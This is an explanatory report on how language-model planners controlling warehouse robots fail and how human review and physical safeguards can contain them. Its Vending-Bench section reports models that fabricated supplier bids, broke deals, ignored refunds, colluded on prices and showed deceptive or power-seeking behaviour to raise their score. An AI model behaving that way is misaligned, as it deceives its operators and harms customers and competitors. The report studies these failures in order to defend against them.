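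A model that is good at writing instructions for a robot may still be bad at correcting the robot's actions. In *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 programmed a robot dog. The model finished four tasks, including connecting to the dog's sensors, in under 10 minutes, compared with 181 minutes for the faster of two human teams the year before. But its program for fetching a beach ball failed because the dog could get behind the ball and knock it towards home, but couldn't control it well enough to bring it back. A researcher approved the model's commands throughout, so even the successes aren't evidence about unreviewed work.

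Longer stretches without feedback make the problem worse. In a simulated test in *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), the models had to plan a robot dog's entire walk from a map, with no camera and no chance to adjust. A few practice runs improved the results on a simple L-shaped hallway, but on a longer course, neither Opus 4.7 nor Claude Mythos Preview completed a single trial, even after 20 practice runs.

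The countermeasure is to store each plan with the few facts it depends on and have ordinary code recheck each fact just before the step that needs it. For R1, the code would check at 13:34 that the east exit was open, before the robot left the slot. It would have to read this from the closure log, not the planner's map. If a check fails, the software cancels the remaining steps and requests a new plan.

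### Repeating an action that has just failed

Replanning doesn't help when R1 stops at the barrier, because the only new information is that a move failed, and that doesn't change the map. A solver given the same map will normally find the same route, so R1 tries the same move again and the log records the same error each time.

Language models can get stuck in a similar way. In another Butter-Bench task, the robot had to reach the kitchen but could drive at most four metres per command, so the model had to split the route into stages. The models repeatedly picked points on a straight line towards the kitchen, regardless of the walls. Claude Opus 4.1 still succeeded in three of its five runs, a success rate that on its own would have hidden the problem. Sharrock and colleagues put these successes down to luck, because the model's failed attempts made the robot drift around a corner until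 it was close enough to finish.

The longest loop occurred during the test's development, when the robot's charging dock malfunctioned with the battery at 19%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was repeatedly told to dock, and its output eventually ran to more than 20 loops and degenerated into pages of melodrama, including a mock musical about docking. The researchers couldn't reproduce this with newer models, although Claude Sonnet 4 used more capitals and emojis after each failed attempt.

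The start of the transcript is more useful to a warehouse developer than the musical. After each of the first two failures, the model's output recommended that a person step in, but the next message repeated the instruction. The surrounding software needed a way to pass the request to somebody, which a better model wouldn't have fixed.

Newer models don't always handle obstacles better. Berman and colleagues also tested navigation around invisible walls, which the model can discover only by failing to get through them. Opus 4.6 scored 15% and its successor, Opus 4.7, scored 3%, even though Opus 4.7 was much better at correcting incomplete turns. On simpler control problems, such as balancing a pendulum, newer Claude models improved more between attempts than older ones did.

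A fixed rule can break the loop. After two identical failures, code removes the failed link from the map for, say, ten minutes and asks for a new plan. If no route remains, it calls a person. In the example, the rule would apply at 13:36. The new plan would bring R2 out to the west first, then R1. If R2 started moving at 13:37, both pallets would be aboard by 13:53. The removal should expire because many obstructions are temporary, and otherwise every person who steps in front of a robot could close a stretch of floor for the rest of the day.

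### Robots that wait for one another

Without that rule, R4 arrives at 13:41 and causes a deadlock that a correct map can no longer resolve. Suppose the planner receives an update at 13:42 that the exit is closed and reroutes R1 to leave by the west. R1 now waits for R2 to back out, R2 waits for R4 to back out, and R4 waits for R2 to move forward so it can reach its slot. Each robot follows the sensible rule of waiting while another robot is in the way, but R2 and R4 will wait for each other until somebody intervenes.

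This deadlock is easy to overlook because waiting is normal and none of the robots needs to report an error. Software can find it by drawing an arrow from each waiting robot to the robot it is waiting for:

R1 → R2 → R4 → R2

If the arrows form a loop, more waiting won't help, and the software has to order one robot to give way. R4 is the obvious choice because it is nearest the entrance and carries nothing.

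At 13:41, before the planner had information about the exit, this method would have found no loop, because R4 was waiting for R2, R2 for R1, and R1 for a barrier. A time limit covers this case. The software can stop sending robots into a narrow aisle once one has stood still there for more than 30 seconds without a planned reason, such as loading. With that limit, R4 would have stayed out of aisle 4, and R2 could have reversed.

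### Steps that nobody can undo

Most of the mistakes so far can be reversed, at least for a while, but the truck's departure and some smaller steps, such as dropping a pallet, cannot. An unreviewed plan can put an irreversible step before the check that should have come first.

Butter-Bench asked a robot to deliver butter and then return to its charger. The model controlling it had to wait until the recipient confirmed taking the butter, or at least tell them it would wait. The six models tested did so in only 3 of 30 runs combined. In one failed run, Grok 4 announced the delivery and sent the robot to its dock six seconds later. People steering the robot succeeded only 67% of the time, so the instructions were probably part of the problem.

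Sometimes a robot has an accident while checking for a hazard. Sharrock and colleagues describe a model that drove a robot closer to some stairs to take a picture and warn the researchers about them. It misjudged the movement and sent the robot over the edge. Models had also deliberately tried to drive the robot down stairs before the researchers told them it had wheels. Adding one sentence to the prompt fixed that, but nobody can list every physical limit of a complicated robot in advance.

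Developers can mark each skill as reversible or irreversible and require a successful check before every irreversible one. A robot should lower a pallet only after a sensor confirms that the space is clear, and dock staff should release the truck only after checking the scanned labels against the order. Developers can find plans that break this rule, even if nothing has gone wrong yet, by searching the logs for checks recorded after the steps they should have preceded.

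### A better score at the expense of everything else

A planner may also score well on its developers' metric and still run the warehouse badly. Suppose the metric is tasks per hour. In the half hour before a truck leaves, one robot can make ten three-minute trips with cartons or three ten-minute trips with pallets. The planner scores more than three times as high if it sends the robot for the cartons and leaves the pallets behind.

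Vending-Bench tests this kind of trade-off over a much longer period by having a language model run a vending-machine business for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices and dealing with suppliers. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the second version adds hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands, and the score is the money balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Ignoring a refund request therefore improves the score, at least in the short term.

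TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 set a record on Vending-Bench while making up supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds. In a version where three models ran competing machines and could email one another, they began to coordinate prices. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, and that Opus 5 had the highest average balance of the three, $11,182.

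Earlier results fit the same pattern. Andon Labs, which runs these tests, had already found deceptive and power-seeking behaviour in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Its post *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes the next model as better behaved but less successful as a business, though it still joined price cartels. Its later post *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) calls Claude Fable 5 a step back towards the earlier models. These results show that a high balance is no evidence of good conduct, but they don't establish that misconduct produced the higher balances, because the models differ in many other ways.

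Trials with real customers have shown that people can manipulate a model into making bad decisions. In 2025, Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The model lost money in the first phase, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). In the second phase, newer models and better tools made the shop profitable, but people could still manipulate the model, and legal problems remained, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real vending machines with more than 500 users and $14,000 in sales, so these trials are still tiny compared with a warehouse operation.

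In a warehouse, the equivalent of the tungsten cubes might be a shift leader who persuades the planner that all his jobs are urgent. Throughput could stay high while other teams' orders wait. Deadlines and order priorities should therefore be constraints on the plan, so that neither persuasion nor a higher score can override them. Managers should also track a few numbers that the planner doesn't optimise, such as missed trucks and the age of the oldest waiting job. If throughput rises while the oldest job keeps getting older, the planner is probably postponing difficult work.

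### How often models write hazardous plans

All these failures can happen without anyone getting hurt. Physical safety benchmarks test whether a model's plan would create a danger such as fire or injury. They use simulated homes, but the way they have developed is relevant to warehouses too.

SafeAgentBench (2024) mostly tested whether a model would refuse a dangerous instruction. Of its 750 tasks, 450 are hazardous. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that models refused only 5–10% of the hazardous instructions and that up to 69% of detailed hazardous tasks led to a risky outcome. Few warehouse operators would ask for something openly dangerous, so a more realistic worry is that the model will carry out a harmless request in a dangerous way.

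*IS-Bench* (2025) includes 161 scenarios and 388 risks. *EMBGuard* (2026) explains that some of the benchmark's safety conditions must hold just before each action, while others need to hold only at the end. Checking only at the end would miss a robot that drove through a crowd before parking correctly.

*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026), the newest and most demanding of these tests, first asked nine models whether each of 1,000 single actions was safe in its surroundings. The models then wrote complete plans for 243 household tasks, such as boiling a potato. The average scene had 96 objects and 12 potential hazards, compared with about 8 objects and 2 hazards in IS-Bench. Every task had a safe plan, and a text-based simulator checked for hazards before each action and at the end.

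The researchers tried several prompts. The basic one contained example plans from hazard-free homes. The fullest one added examples of avoiding hazards, written safety guidelines and an instruction to check the plan for dangers before carrying it out. The table gives results for five of the models.

| Model | Unsafe single actions recognised | Tasks completed, basic prompt | Completed safely, basic prompt | Tasks completed, full prompt | Completed safely, full prompt |
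|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 93.4% | 35.8% | 90.1% | 78.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.4% | 82.3% | 25.9% | 78.6% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.4% | 83.1% | 25.1% | 60.9% | 48.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 72.4% | 16.5% | 67.9% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.8% | 55.6% | 15.6% | 51.2% | 30.6% |

Gemini 3 Pro identified almost every unsafe action when asked about it directly, yet most of the plans it completed with the basic prompt contained a hazard. Lack of knowledge is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for these hazards. The single-action test included a reminder about safety, while the basic planning prompt asked only for a plan. A language model also writes a plan as a sequence of steps without inherently simulating how each step changes the situation, as Fan and colleagues point out.

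Self-review made plans safer but sometimes stopped them from working. With only examples and guidelines, GPT-5-mini completed 79.8% of all tasks and safely completed 53.1% of all tasks. Adding self-review lowered these figures to 60.9% and 48.2%. Models could also be too cautious about single actions. Gemini 3 Pro wrongly rejected about 23% of the safe ones.

These percentages overstate the danger in one respect, because they count an open cupboard or a dirty plate as a hazard. But GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also triggered roughly 15% of the high-severity hazards on average, which include switching on a microwave with a sponge inside. The test was also easier than a warehouse would be, because the models received a complete and correct description of the home, and the guidelines summarised the hazards being tested.

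In 62% of Gemini 3 Pro's unsafe tasks, the hazard was something left behind at the end, such as an appliance that was still on. A warehouse planner could similarly complete a delivery but leave an empty robot parked across a fire exit. The delivery record would not show the problem, so a final check should cover where the robots end up as well as where the pallets do.

### From a small collision to a closed warehouse

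On 16 July 2021, three robots collided on the grid at the online grocer Ocado's warehouse in Erith, London, and started a fire. Around 800 staff left the building, and about 100 firefighters attended with fifteen fire engines. London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) reports that the first call came at 12:42 and that crews had the fire under control at 02:17 the next morning, more than 13 hours later.

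Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) reports that nobody was injured and that the fire damaged less than 1% of the grid. The company credits sprinklers and other measures, many of them introduced after a 2019 safety review. Its Andover warehouse had burned down that year, according to Sharecast News. Thousands of customers still had their orders cancelled or moved to other sites, according to The Grocer, and the grid didn't fulfil new orders until the following week.

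The collision at Ocado Group's Erith warehouse involved three robots, but the fire and evacuation that followed stopped everyone else's work. A collision check or a fire barrier can interrupt such a chain of events, whatever software produced the plan. Generative planning almost certainly played no part in the accident. Ocado Group's statement doesn't describe the control software, but the accident happened when conventional software ran robot fleets, before early language-model planners such as SayCan appeared in 2022.

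Berman and colleagues traced two much smaller mishaps directly to a language model's decisions. Both happened in tests with a real robot dog, not a warehouse robot. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a small bin ahead but concluded that the bin was out of the way because it appeared to the left of a crosshair on the camera image. The dog walked into the bin, caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres before staff stopped the robot. In the other, Grok 4.1 Fast saw its target reflected in a glass door and sent the dog charging at the glass, but staff stopped it in time.

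In both cases, the researchers could read the model's reasoning and find the error. Public accident reports rarely include enough detail for this. In its statement, Ocado Group attributed the fire to the collision but didn't explain why the robots collided. A similar statement about a future accident wouldn't reveal whether a generative model had planned the job, so public reports are a poor guide to how often such planners cause harm. To trace an accident to a planner, a site has to keep the plan, the data used to make it and the exact version of the model.

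### The same mistake at every site

Ocado could move some of Erith's orders because its other warehouses were still working. But if every site uses the same planner, one error may affect all of them at once. Suppose a carrier starts sending departure times in UTC instead of local time, and the model misreads them. Every site that uses the carrier will then miss trucks on the same day, even though each has its own robots, stock and staff.

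Average failure rates don't reveal this risk. Take 20 sites, each with a 1% chance of a serious planning failure on any given day. The average is 0.2 failures per day, whether or not the failures are connected:

| | Independent failures | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Days with at least one failure | 18% | 1% |
| Days with five or more failures | About 1 in 730,000 | 1 in 100 |

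If a company's 20 sites failed independently, five would fail on the same day about once every 2,000 years. All 20 would fail together three or four times a year if their failures had a single shared cause. Real companies fall somewhere in between because their sites have different layouts and data, but a company with only enough spare capacity to cover one closed site may be badly unprepared for several failing at once.

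Errors can spread through model updates. Opus 4.7 did better than Opus 4.6 on some navigation tasks but lost most of 4.6's small success rate with invisible walls. A company that installed such an update everywhere at once could lose the same skill at every site. It is safer to update one site first and leave the others on the old version until the new one has handled the full range of jobs.

Buying models from different suppliers may help less than it seems. The six models that failed to notice the absent person in Butter-Bench came from five companies. Different suppliers may train their models on similar material. A second model that reads the same wrong departure time is also likely to make the same mistake. A conventional program that rejects any departure time without a time zone would protect every site, whichever model the site uses.

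Local managers may each see only one strange plan and treat it as a local problem, so somebody has to compare failures across sites. Ideally, they would group the failures by the assumption that proved wrong rather than by the robot that stopped, since robots at different sites may stop for unrelated reasons. If five sites have the wrong departure time from the same carrier, the other sites need to stop using that data before their next trucks leave.

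## Deciding which plans a person must approve

A person could have discovered the closed exit in the two-pallet job by reading the route at 13:30, noticing R1 at the barrier at 13:35, or going through the logs the next morning. The first two, approval and supervision, could have saved the delivery. The third, an audit, could only have stopped later plans from failing the same way, but it would not have delayed the robots. A site that produces hundreds of plans an hour can't have a person approve them all, so it has to decide which ones need approval.

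### Before, during and after the job

With a human in the loop, the robots wait until a person approves the plan. With a human on the loop, they act within set limits while a person watches and can step in. In an audit, a person examines finished missions, usually a sample.

| | Time the person has | What it can prevent | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | As long as the robots can wait, about 10 minutes for the two pallets | Wrong pallets, forbidden routes, irreversible steps in the wrong order | Trouble that starts after approval |
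| Supervision during action | From the first visible sign to the last chance to recover, 9 minutes after R1 stops | Delays and blockages that build up slowly | Collisions and dropped loads, which take seconds |
| Audit afterwards | Hours or days | The same fault in later plans | The fault that has already happened |

A supervisor might need three seconds to see a problem and press a button, and in that time a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 4.5 metres. The robot's own sensors and brakes therefore have to prevent collisions, even when someone is watching the screen closely.

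Supervision can also lead to a late takeover, in which a person gets control with too little time or information to use it. Suppose the fleet software alerts a supervisor at 13:38, when R1 is due at the dock. She must get R2 moving by 13:44 for both pallets to make the truck. If she needs four minutes to work out that R1 is at a barrier with R2 behind it, R4 will have entered the aisle by then, and she will have two minutes left to move R4 and then R2.

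A person approving a plan has more time to think but less information. At 13:30 a reviewer can see that the stock record conflicts with the slot's capacity, but not how many pallets are in the slot. Engineers can sometimes approve the planner instead of its plans, as in the code review in Late Autumn, but this doesn't work for a language model that writes a new plan for every request.

### What warehouses let agents do alone

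Maritime Logistics Professional's *Study Finds AI Likely to Make More Than 25% of Warehouse Operational* (2026) reports on a survey by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Mecalux of nearly 2,000 supply chain and warehouse professionals in 21 countries. Respondents said that agents act without human approval on inventory movements in 51% of agentic use cases, on data corrections in 42%, on commitments to customers in 22% and on financial decisions in 12%. The most common form of oversight was a human on the loop.

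These shares roughly follow how easily a company can undo a mistake. Having a robot bring back a pallet is easier than withdrawing a promise to a customer. Infobae's *Más autonomía para la IA y nuevas preguntas sobre el rol humano* (2026) describes an academic analysis that recommends this division, in which agents handle routine, reversible decisions of limited cost and people make those that are strategic or hard to reverse. Data corrections fit the pattern less well. A wrong correction to a stock record can send robots to the wrong slot for weeks, and it may overwrite the evidence needed to find the mistake.

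The percentages count use cases, so 51% doesn't mean that half of all inventory movements go ahead without approval. They also don't measure how many of these agents direct robots. The answers are self-reported, and Mecalux, one of the survey's two sponsors, sells warehouse systems and benefits if adoption looks widespread, though this doesn't make the results wrong. The MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics' *intelligent logistics systems lab* page describes the company as the lab's strategic research partner. About three in four applications had been at their current stage of deployment for less than a year, so many respondents may not have seen a rare failure yet.

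MHL News also reports that significant, documented gains from agents were about twice as common among surveyed companies with comprehensive, actively enforced AI rules (46% versus 23%). The difference remained after the researchers controlled for deployment status, region, industry and budget, though they caution that this doesn't prove the rules caused the gains. Companies that enforce written rules are probably also better at documenting their results, which could explain part of the gap. The gains are also improvements in each application's target, which isn't necessarily safety.

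Amazon's Project Eluna recommends actions and leaves the decision to a manager. According to Amazon, the system combines past and live data from a building to anticipate bottlenecks, so that managers don't have to watch dozens of dashboards. A manager can ask, for example, where to move staff to avoid a bottleneck. Amazon planned a pilot at a fulfilment centre in Tennessee for the 2025 holiday season, starting with sorting, and wants Eluna to help plan staff rotations and maintenance later.

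Amazon doesn't appear to have published any results from the pilot. In February 2026 it updated the announcement to say it had stopped using Blue Jay, a system of robotic arms introduced alongside Eluna, but the update didn't mention Eluna. To judge the pilot, outsiders would need to know how often managers followed the recommendations, how often the recommendations were wrong, and how often managers noticed the errors. A high acceptance rate alone could mean that the advice was good or that nobody checked it.

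Another Amazon project gives more of the planning to the robot. Davey reports in *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in $12bln Europe push* that the next version of Proteus, a robot that moves carts, will take conversational requests and work out the priority, route and timing itself. It is due in Europe in the first half of 2027. The current Proteus works only in dock areas, but the new one can cross the warehouse floor, so employees will hand over more of the planning to a robot that works in more places.

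### How much review a site can afford

Suppose a site produces 600 plans an hour and a person takes 45 seconds to review each one. Reviewing them all would take 600 × 45 = 27,000 seconds, or 7.5 hours of work every hour, so the site would need 7.5 reviewers working without breaks. If the site sends only 4% of the plans to review, one person can check those 24 plans an hour in 18 minutes.

The other 42 minutes are useful as slack, because plans don't arrive evenly. If they arrive at random and every review takes the same time, the average wait before a review starts is:

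wait = ρT / (2(1 − ρ))

Here ρ is the share of the hour that the reviewer is busy, and T is the time per review. Sending 4% of plans to the reviewer makes ρ = 0.3, and the average wait is about 10 seconds. Sending 12% keeps the reviewer busy for 54 minutes an hour, and the average wait rises to almost three and a half minutes. Plans can also arrive in bursts rather than at random. If a blocked main aisle produces 20 doubtful plans at once, the last one waits more than 14 minutes, which is longer than the two-pallet job can be delayed.

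A waiting plan also gets out of date, so code has to recheck the robots' positions after the person approves it.

The number of faults that get through depends on which plans the reviewer sees and how many faults the reviewer catches:

remaining faults = N × f × (1 − r × c)

N is the number of plans and f is the share with a fault that automated checks missed. Of those faulty plans, r is the share that reaches the reviewer, and c is the share of these that the reviewer catches. Suppose 2% of the 600 plans each hour, or 12, have such a fault.

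| Plans reviewed | Faulty plans among them | Review time per hour | Faults left if the reviewer catches 80% | Faults left if the reviewer catches 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4%, chosen at random | 0.5 | 18 minutes | 11.6 | 11.9 |
| 4%, chosen by good rules | 9 | 18 minutes | 4.8 | 9.3 |
| All | 12 | 7.5 hours | 2.4 | 8.4 |

Reviewing the right 24 plans carefully leaves fewer faults than reviewing all 600 carelessly. But rules would have to be very good to pick out nine of the 12 faulty plans, and a site can't know its rules are that good unless someone also audits plans that skipped review.

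The formula leaves out the faults that reviewers can introduce. If they spoil 1% of the sound plans they see, reviewing every plan adds about six faults an hour, half the original number, while reviewing only the 24 chosen plans adds about one every seven hours.

### Why people approve bad plans

Automation bias means accepting a machine's proposal without adequate checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error it causes. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for instance by approving a route through a closed exit. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem, such as a robot with too little charge for the trip, because the software didn't flag it.

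Limited attention explains part of this, and *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) adds that a language model's fluent explanations make its output more credible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in an annotation task. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they had a more favourable view of AI. A review screen that lets people approve a plan with one click but requires a written reason to reject it would probably make them less likely to reject faulty plans.

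In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use a language-model agent for six everyday tasks in simulation, such as making payments and booking flights. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, correct the agent while it worked, do both, or do neither. Three of the six plans were flawed, but participants mostly trusted those as well. Depending on the task and group, a score for how well their trust matched the plan's quality ranged from 0.03 to 0.27 for the flawed plans and from 0.75 to 0.97 for the sound ones.

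Editing clearly improved only one of the flawed plans. That plan combined two actions in one step, and the agent missed one of the transactions. Letting people edit the plan raised the task's success rate from 0% to 10–13%. On the three sound plans, editing lowered the average quality score from 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8, which supports the worry that reviewers can spoil good plans.

Supervising the agent's actions caught errors that approving its plan could not. In one task, the plan was sound, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Letting people correct its actions raised the success rate from 3–6% to 22–23%, though more than three quarters of attempts still failed. Taking part in both planning and execution also increased participants' mental workload.

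*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether asking reviewers questions makes them more careful. The study gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a control group got no questions. People accepted faulty work least often after the questions about assumptions and most often after the "what if" questions. Those two groups differed significantly from each other, but not from the control group.

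The paper recommends asking about assumptions, but its evidence conflicts. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the group that was asked about assumptions had less than half the control group's odds of judging the work accurately. The adjusted analysis also reverses the order of easy and hard tasks, so the researchers may have coded accuracy backwards there. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is weak support for asking any particular question.

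Experts make these mistakes too. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms from 40 cases with AI suggestions, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. Wrong suggestions cut inexperienced readers' share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced readers' share fell less, but still dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%.

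In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made their own estimate from a tissue sample before they saw the AI's advice. The advice moved their estimate across the decision threshold in 67 of 560 assessments. They corrected a mistake in 29 and abandoned a correct judgement in 38, about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure didn't make them abandon correct judgements more often, but it seemed to make those errors larger.

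Reviewers could get worse over time as they lose skill. *Trusting the Tool* cites work on language-model assistance in which fluent help gave people a strong sense of understanding but the least actual learning. A shift leader who used to plan dock moves and now only approves them might gradually stop noticing that a trip takes too long. The evidence for this in warehouses is thin, but an easy precaution is to have reviewers plan a few missions themselves each week and compare the results with the planner's.

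### When approval is worth the delay

Review can work much better than these experiments suggest. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists worked both with and without AI. Their accuracy fell after AI advice in 32 of 5,264 observations, or 0.6%. This rate is low partly because the model was wrong in only 120 observations. Pathologists did worse because they adopted the model's mistake in 12 observations, or about 10% of its mistakes, which is a much better result than in the mammogram experiment.

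The reviewers' motivation may explain some of the difference between studies. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, while all four that found no bias used experts on tasks that matched their expertise. The two experiments on plans also used online workers, so a dock supervisor checking her own dock would probably do better. But the mammogram readers were also experts doing a familiar kind of task, so expertise isn't enough by itself.

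Reviewers also differ in what they object to. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), two people independently reviewed the same 60 AI outputs and agreed on 83.3% of them. The paper's chance-corrected score was only 0.359, where 1 is perfect agreement, which implies that they would have agreed on about 74% by chance. A site's decision on a doubtful plan may therefore depend on which reviewer is on shift.

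There is a good argument that routine approval adds delay without making the site safer. If only 2% of plans are faulty, a reviewer can approve everything and be right 98% of the time, and so comes to feel that checking isn't worth the effort. Robots stand idle while they wait for approval, and managers may feel safe enough to neglect the automated checks. Code can compare a route with the closure log in milliseconds, and its accuracy doesn't drop as it checks more plans.

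This argument is persuasive for anything code can check, but a person may know things that aren't in any database. The supervisor who closed the exit knows it is closed even if she hasn't logged it yet, and the operator knows which pallets he meant. Approval is worthwhile when the person has such knowledge, has time to use it and sees few enough plans to stay alert. Some sites may also have a legal duty to keep a person in charge of certain decisions, even when approval wouldn't otherwise be worthwhile.

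### A procedure for routing plans

Fixed code should decide which plans go to a person, because a planner's own confidence is a poor guide to its mistakes. The code could work through these steps:

1. Run the automated checks and return any plan that fails to the planner. Nobody should spend 45 seconds on a plan that software can already reject.
2. Look for steps that are hard to undo, such as releasing a truck or setting down dangerous goods. A person approves each of these just before it happens, and the robots can do the reversible work in the meantime.
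3. Look for people near the route. If robots will enter an area where people are on foot outside the usual arrangements, such as during a repair, someone who can see that area approves the plan.
4. Compare the plan with earlier ones. It goes to review if it includes an action, load or route that the site hasn't used before, or if engineers have just changed the model.
5. Look for uncertainty, such as conflicting records, unconfirmed values or a conformal prediction set with more than one option. The person gets a specific question, which is usually quicker to answer than a request to approve the whole plan.
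6. Let the remaining plans run within set limits under supervision, and audit a random sample of them.

| Plan | Hard to undo | People nearby | New | Uncertain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring a shelf to its usual station | No | No | No | No | Run, and audit a sample |
| Two pallets to dock 2 by 14:00 | Only the truck's departure | No | No | Yes, the slot's records conflict | Ask about the slot while R1 drives towards it |
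| First delivery through a new doorway | No | No | Yes | No | Approve the first few runs |
| Move a leaking drum past a walkway | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Approve on the spot before any movement |

Letting the robots start the reversible steps saves time. Robots used this way resemble the semiautonomous agents that the research company Gartner expects to spread. According to MHL News, these agents recommend or partly carry out multistep work while people stay involved in critical decisions.

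The software also needs a rule for when nobody answers a request for approval. Silence shouldn't count as approval, but holding every robot can make a pallet miss its truck. For the two-pallet job, a sensible default is to let R1 collect its pallet by a route someone has confirmed and keep R2 outside the aisle.

If the rules require review of more plans than one person can handle, the site shouldn't shorten each review. Engineers can turn the most common reasons for rejection into automated checks. They can also occasionally add a plan with a known fault to the queue, blocked from reaching the robots, to measure how many faults reviewers catch.

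### What the reviewer needs to see

A reviewer with 45 seconds can't read the whole plan and the state record. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone. A few checkable facts are therefore more useful to the reviewer than a paragraph justifying the model's route.

Suppose the software at dock 2 has no access to the closure log and sends the two-pallet plan to a supervisor because the slot's records conflict. Her screen could show this:

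| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Request | P-201 and P-202 aboard the truck at dock 2 by 14:00 |
| Changes from the usual plan | Two robots in aisle 4, one minute apart, instead of one |
| Assumption 1 | Slot A4-07 holds both pallets. Last scans: 09:12 and 11:47. Recorded capacity: one pallet |
| Assumption 2 | The east exit of aisle 4 is open. Source: site map, 3 March |
| Answer needed by | 13:34, before R1 leaves the slot |
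| Choices | Approve; keep R2 outside the aisle; change the exit; stop both robots |

The list of changes saves her from rereading parts of the plan that are the same every day. But it wouldn't reveal the closed exit, because robots normally leave by the east exit, which closed only 20 minutes earlier. She can find that error only from the second assumption, and the date next to it shows that the map may be out of date. The screen should therefore list the assumptions the plan depends on, even the ordinary ones.

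The software could also ask her which exits are open before it shows the planned route. *Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely less on AI when they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. Ghosh and colleagues warn that the measures that best reduce over-reliance often annoy people, so a site might ask such questions only for plans with an irreversible step.

Finally, she needs a reliable way to stop the robots. Because fleet control can't change a stretch of route it has already released, a button that only deletes future steps could leave R2 driving into the aisle behind R1. The screen should show where each robot will stop and then confirm that it has. It should also let her hold a robot outside the aisle or send it back, since stopping both inside would block everyone else.

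## Limiting the harm a wrong plan can do

A supervisor may press the stop button too late, and a validator may rely on the same wrong map as the planner. Engineers should therefore assume that some wrong plans will reach the robots and make sure those plans can't injure anyone.

One way to test a design is to assume the planner sends the worst command it has permission to send, then check what would keep that command from hurting someone. The design fails if the only protection is that the model is unlikely to send it.

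Extra layers of protection help only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose one plan in 1,000 sends a robot towards a person, a zone check misses one in 1,000 of those plans, and the robot's own scanner misses one person in 1,000. If the failures are independent, a robot hits someone about once in a billion plans. But if the zone check uses the planner's map, and errors in that map cause the bad plans, the check will pass all of them and the rate rises to about one in a million.

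### Layers from the robot to the site

The safety layer closest to the danger is on the robot itself, where a laser scanner typically monitors the floor ahead and a safety controller brakes when anything enters a set area called the protective field. This braking doesn't depend on the planner, so it works just as well when the plan is wrong. People can also press an emergency stop. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), allows emergency stops only as a backup to other safeguards.

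Speed limits reduce both the chance of an impact and its force. A robot and pallet that together weigh 800 kg carry 900 joules of energy at 1.5 metres per second, but only 36 joules at 0.3 metres per second. Force limits are more useful on case-picking arms, which are often light enough to stop on contact. The robot should enforce both limits itself, so that the planner can set a speed below the limit but never above it.

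Zones keep people and robots apart. A fence protects a robot-only area, with a gate that stops the robots when someone opens it. Walkways and repair areas may be closed to robots. The robot or a physical barrier should enforce the boundary, because a line that exists only on the planner's map gives no protection when the map is wrong. In the two-pallet job, the barrier at the east exit caused the truck to leave without its pallets, but it also kept R1 away from whatever was behind the barrier.

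The next layer limits which commands the planner can send. Its login to fleet control should lack the right to send forbidden commands, since a model can ignore an instruction in its prompt. For the two-pallet site, the permissions could look like this:

| Command | Can the planner send it? | Condition enforced by ordinary code |
|---|---|---|
| Carry a pallet to a dock | Yes | The pallet is in the request and within the robot's weight limit |
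| Hold a robot outside an aisle | Yes | The waiting place is on an approved list |
| Enter an aisle where people are working | With a person's approval | The approval names the robot and expires after a few minutes |
| Raise a speed limit or shrink a protective field | No | – |
| Reopen a closed zone | No | – |
| Restart robots after an emergency stop | No | – |

Permissions should also cap quantities, such as the number of robots in one aisle. A hundred orders to visit dock 2 may each be allowed, but together they would block the dock.

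### Stopping a loaded robot

A robot continues at full speed while its scanner and controller react, and then it slows down. Its stopping distance is:

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

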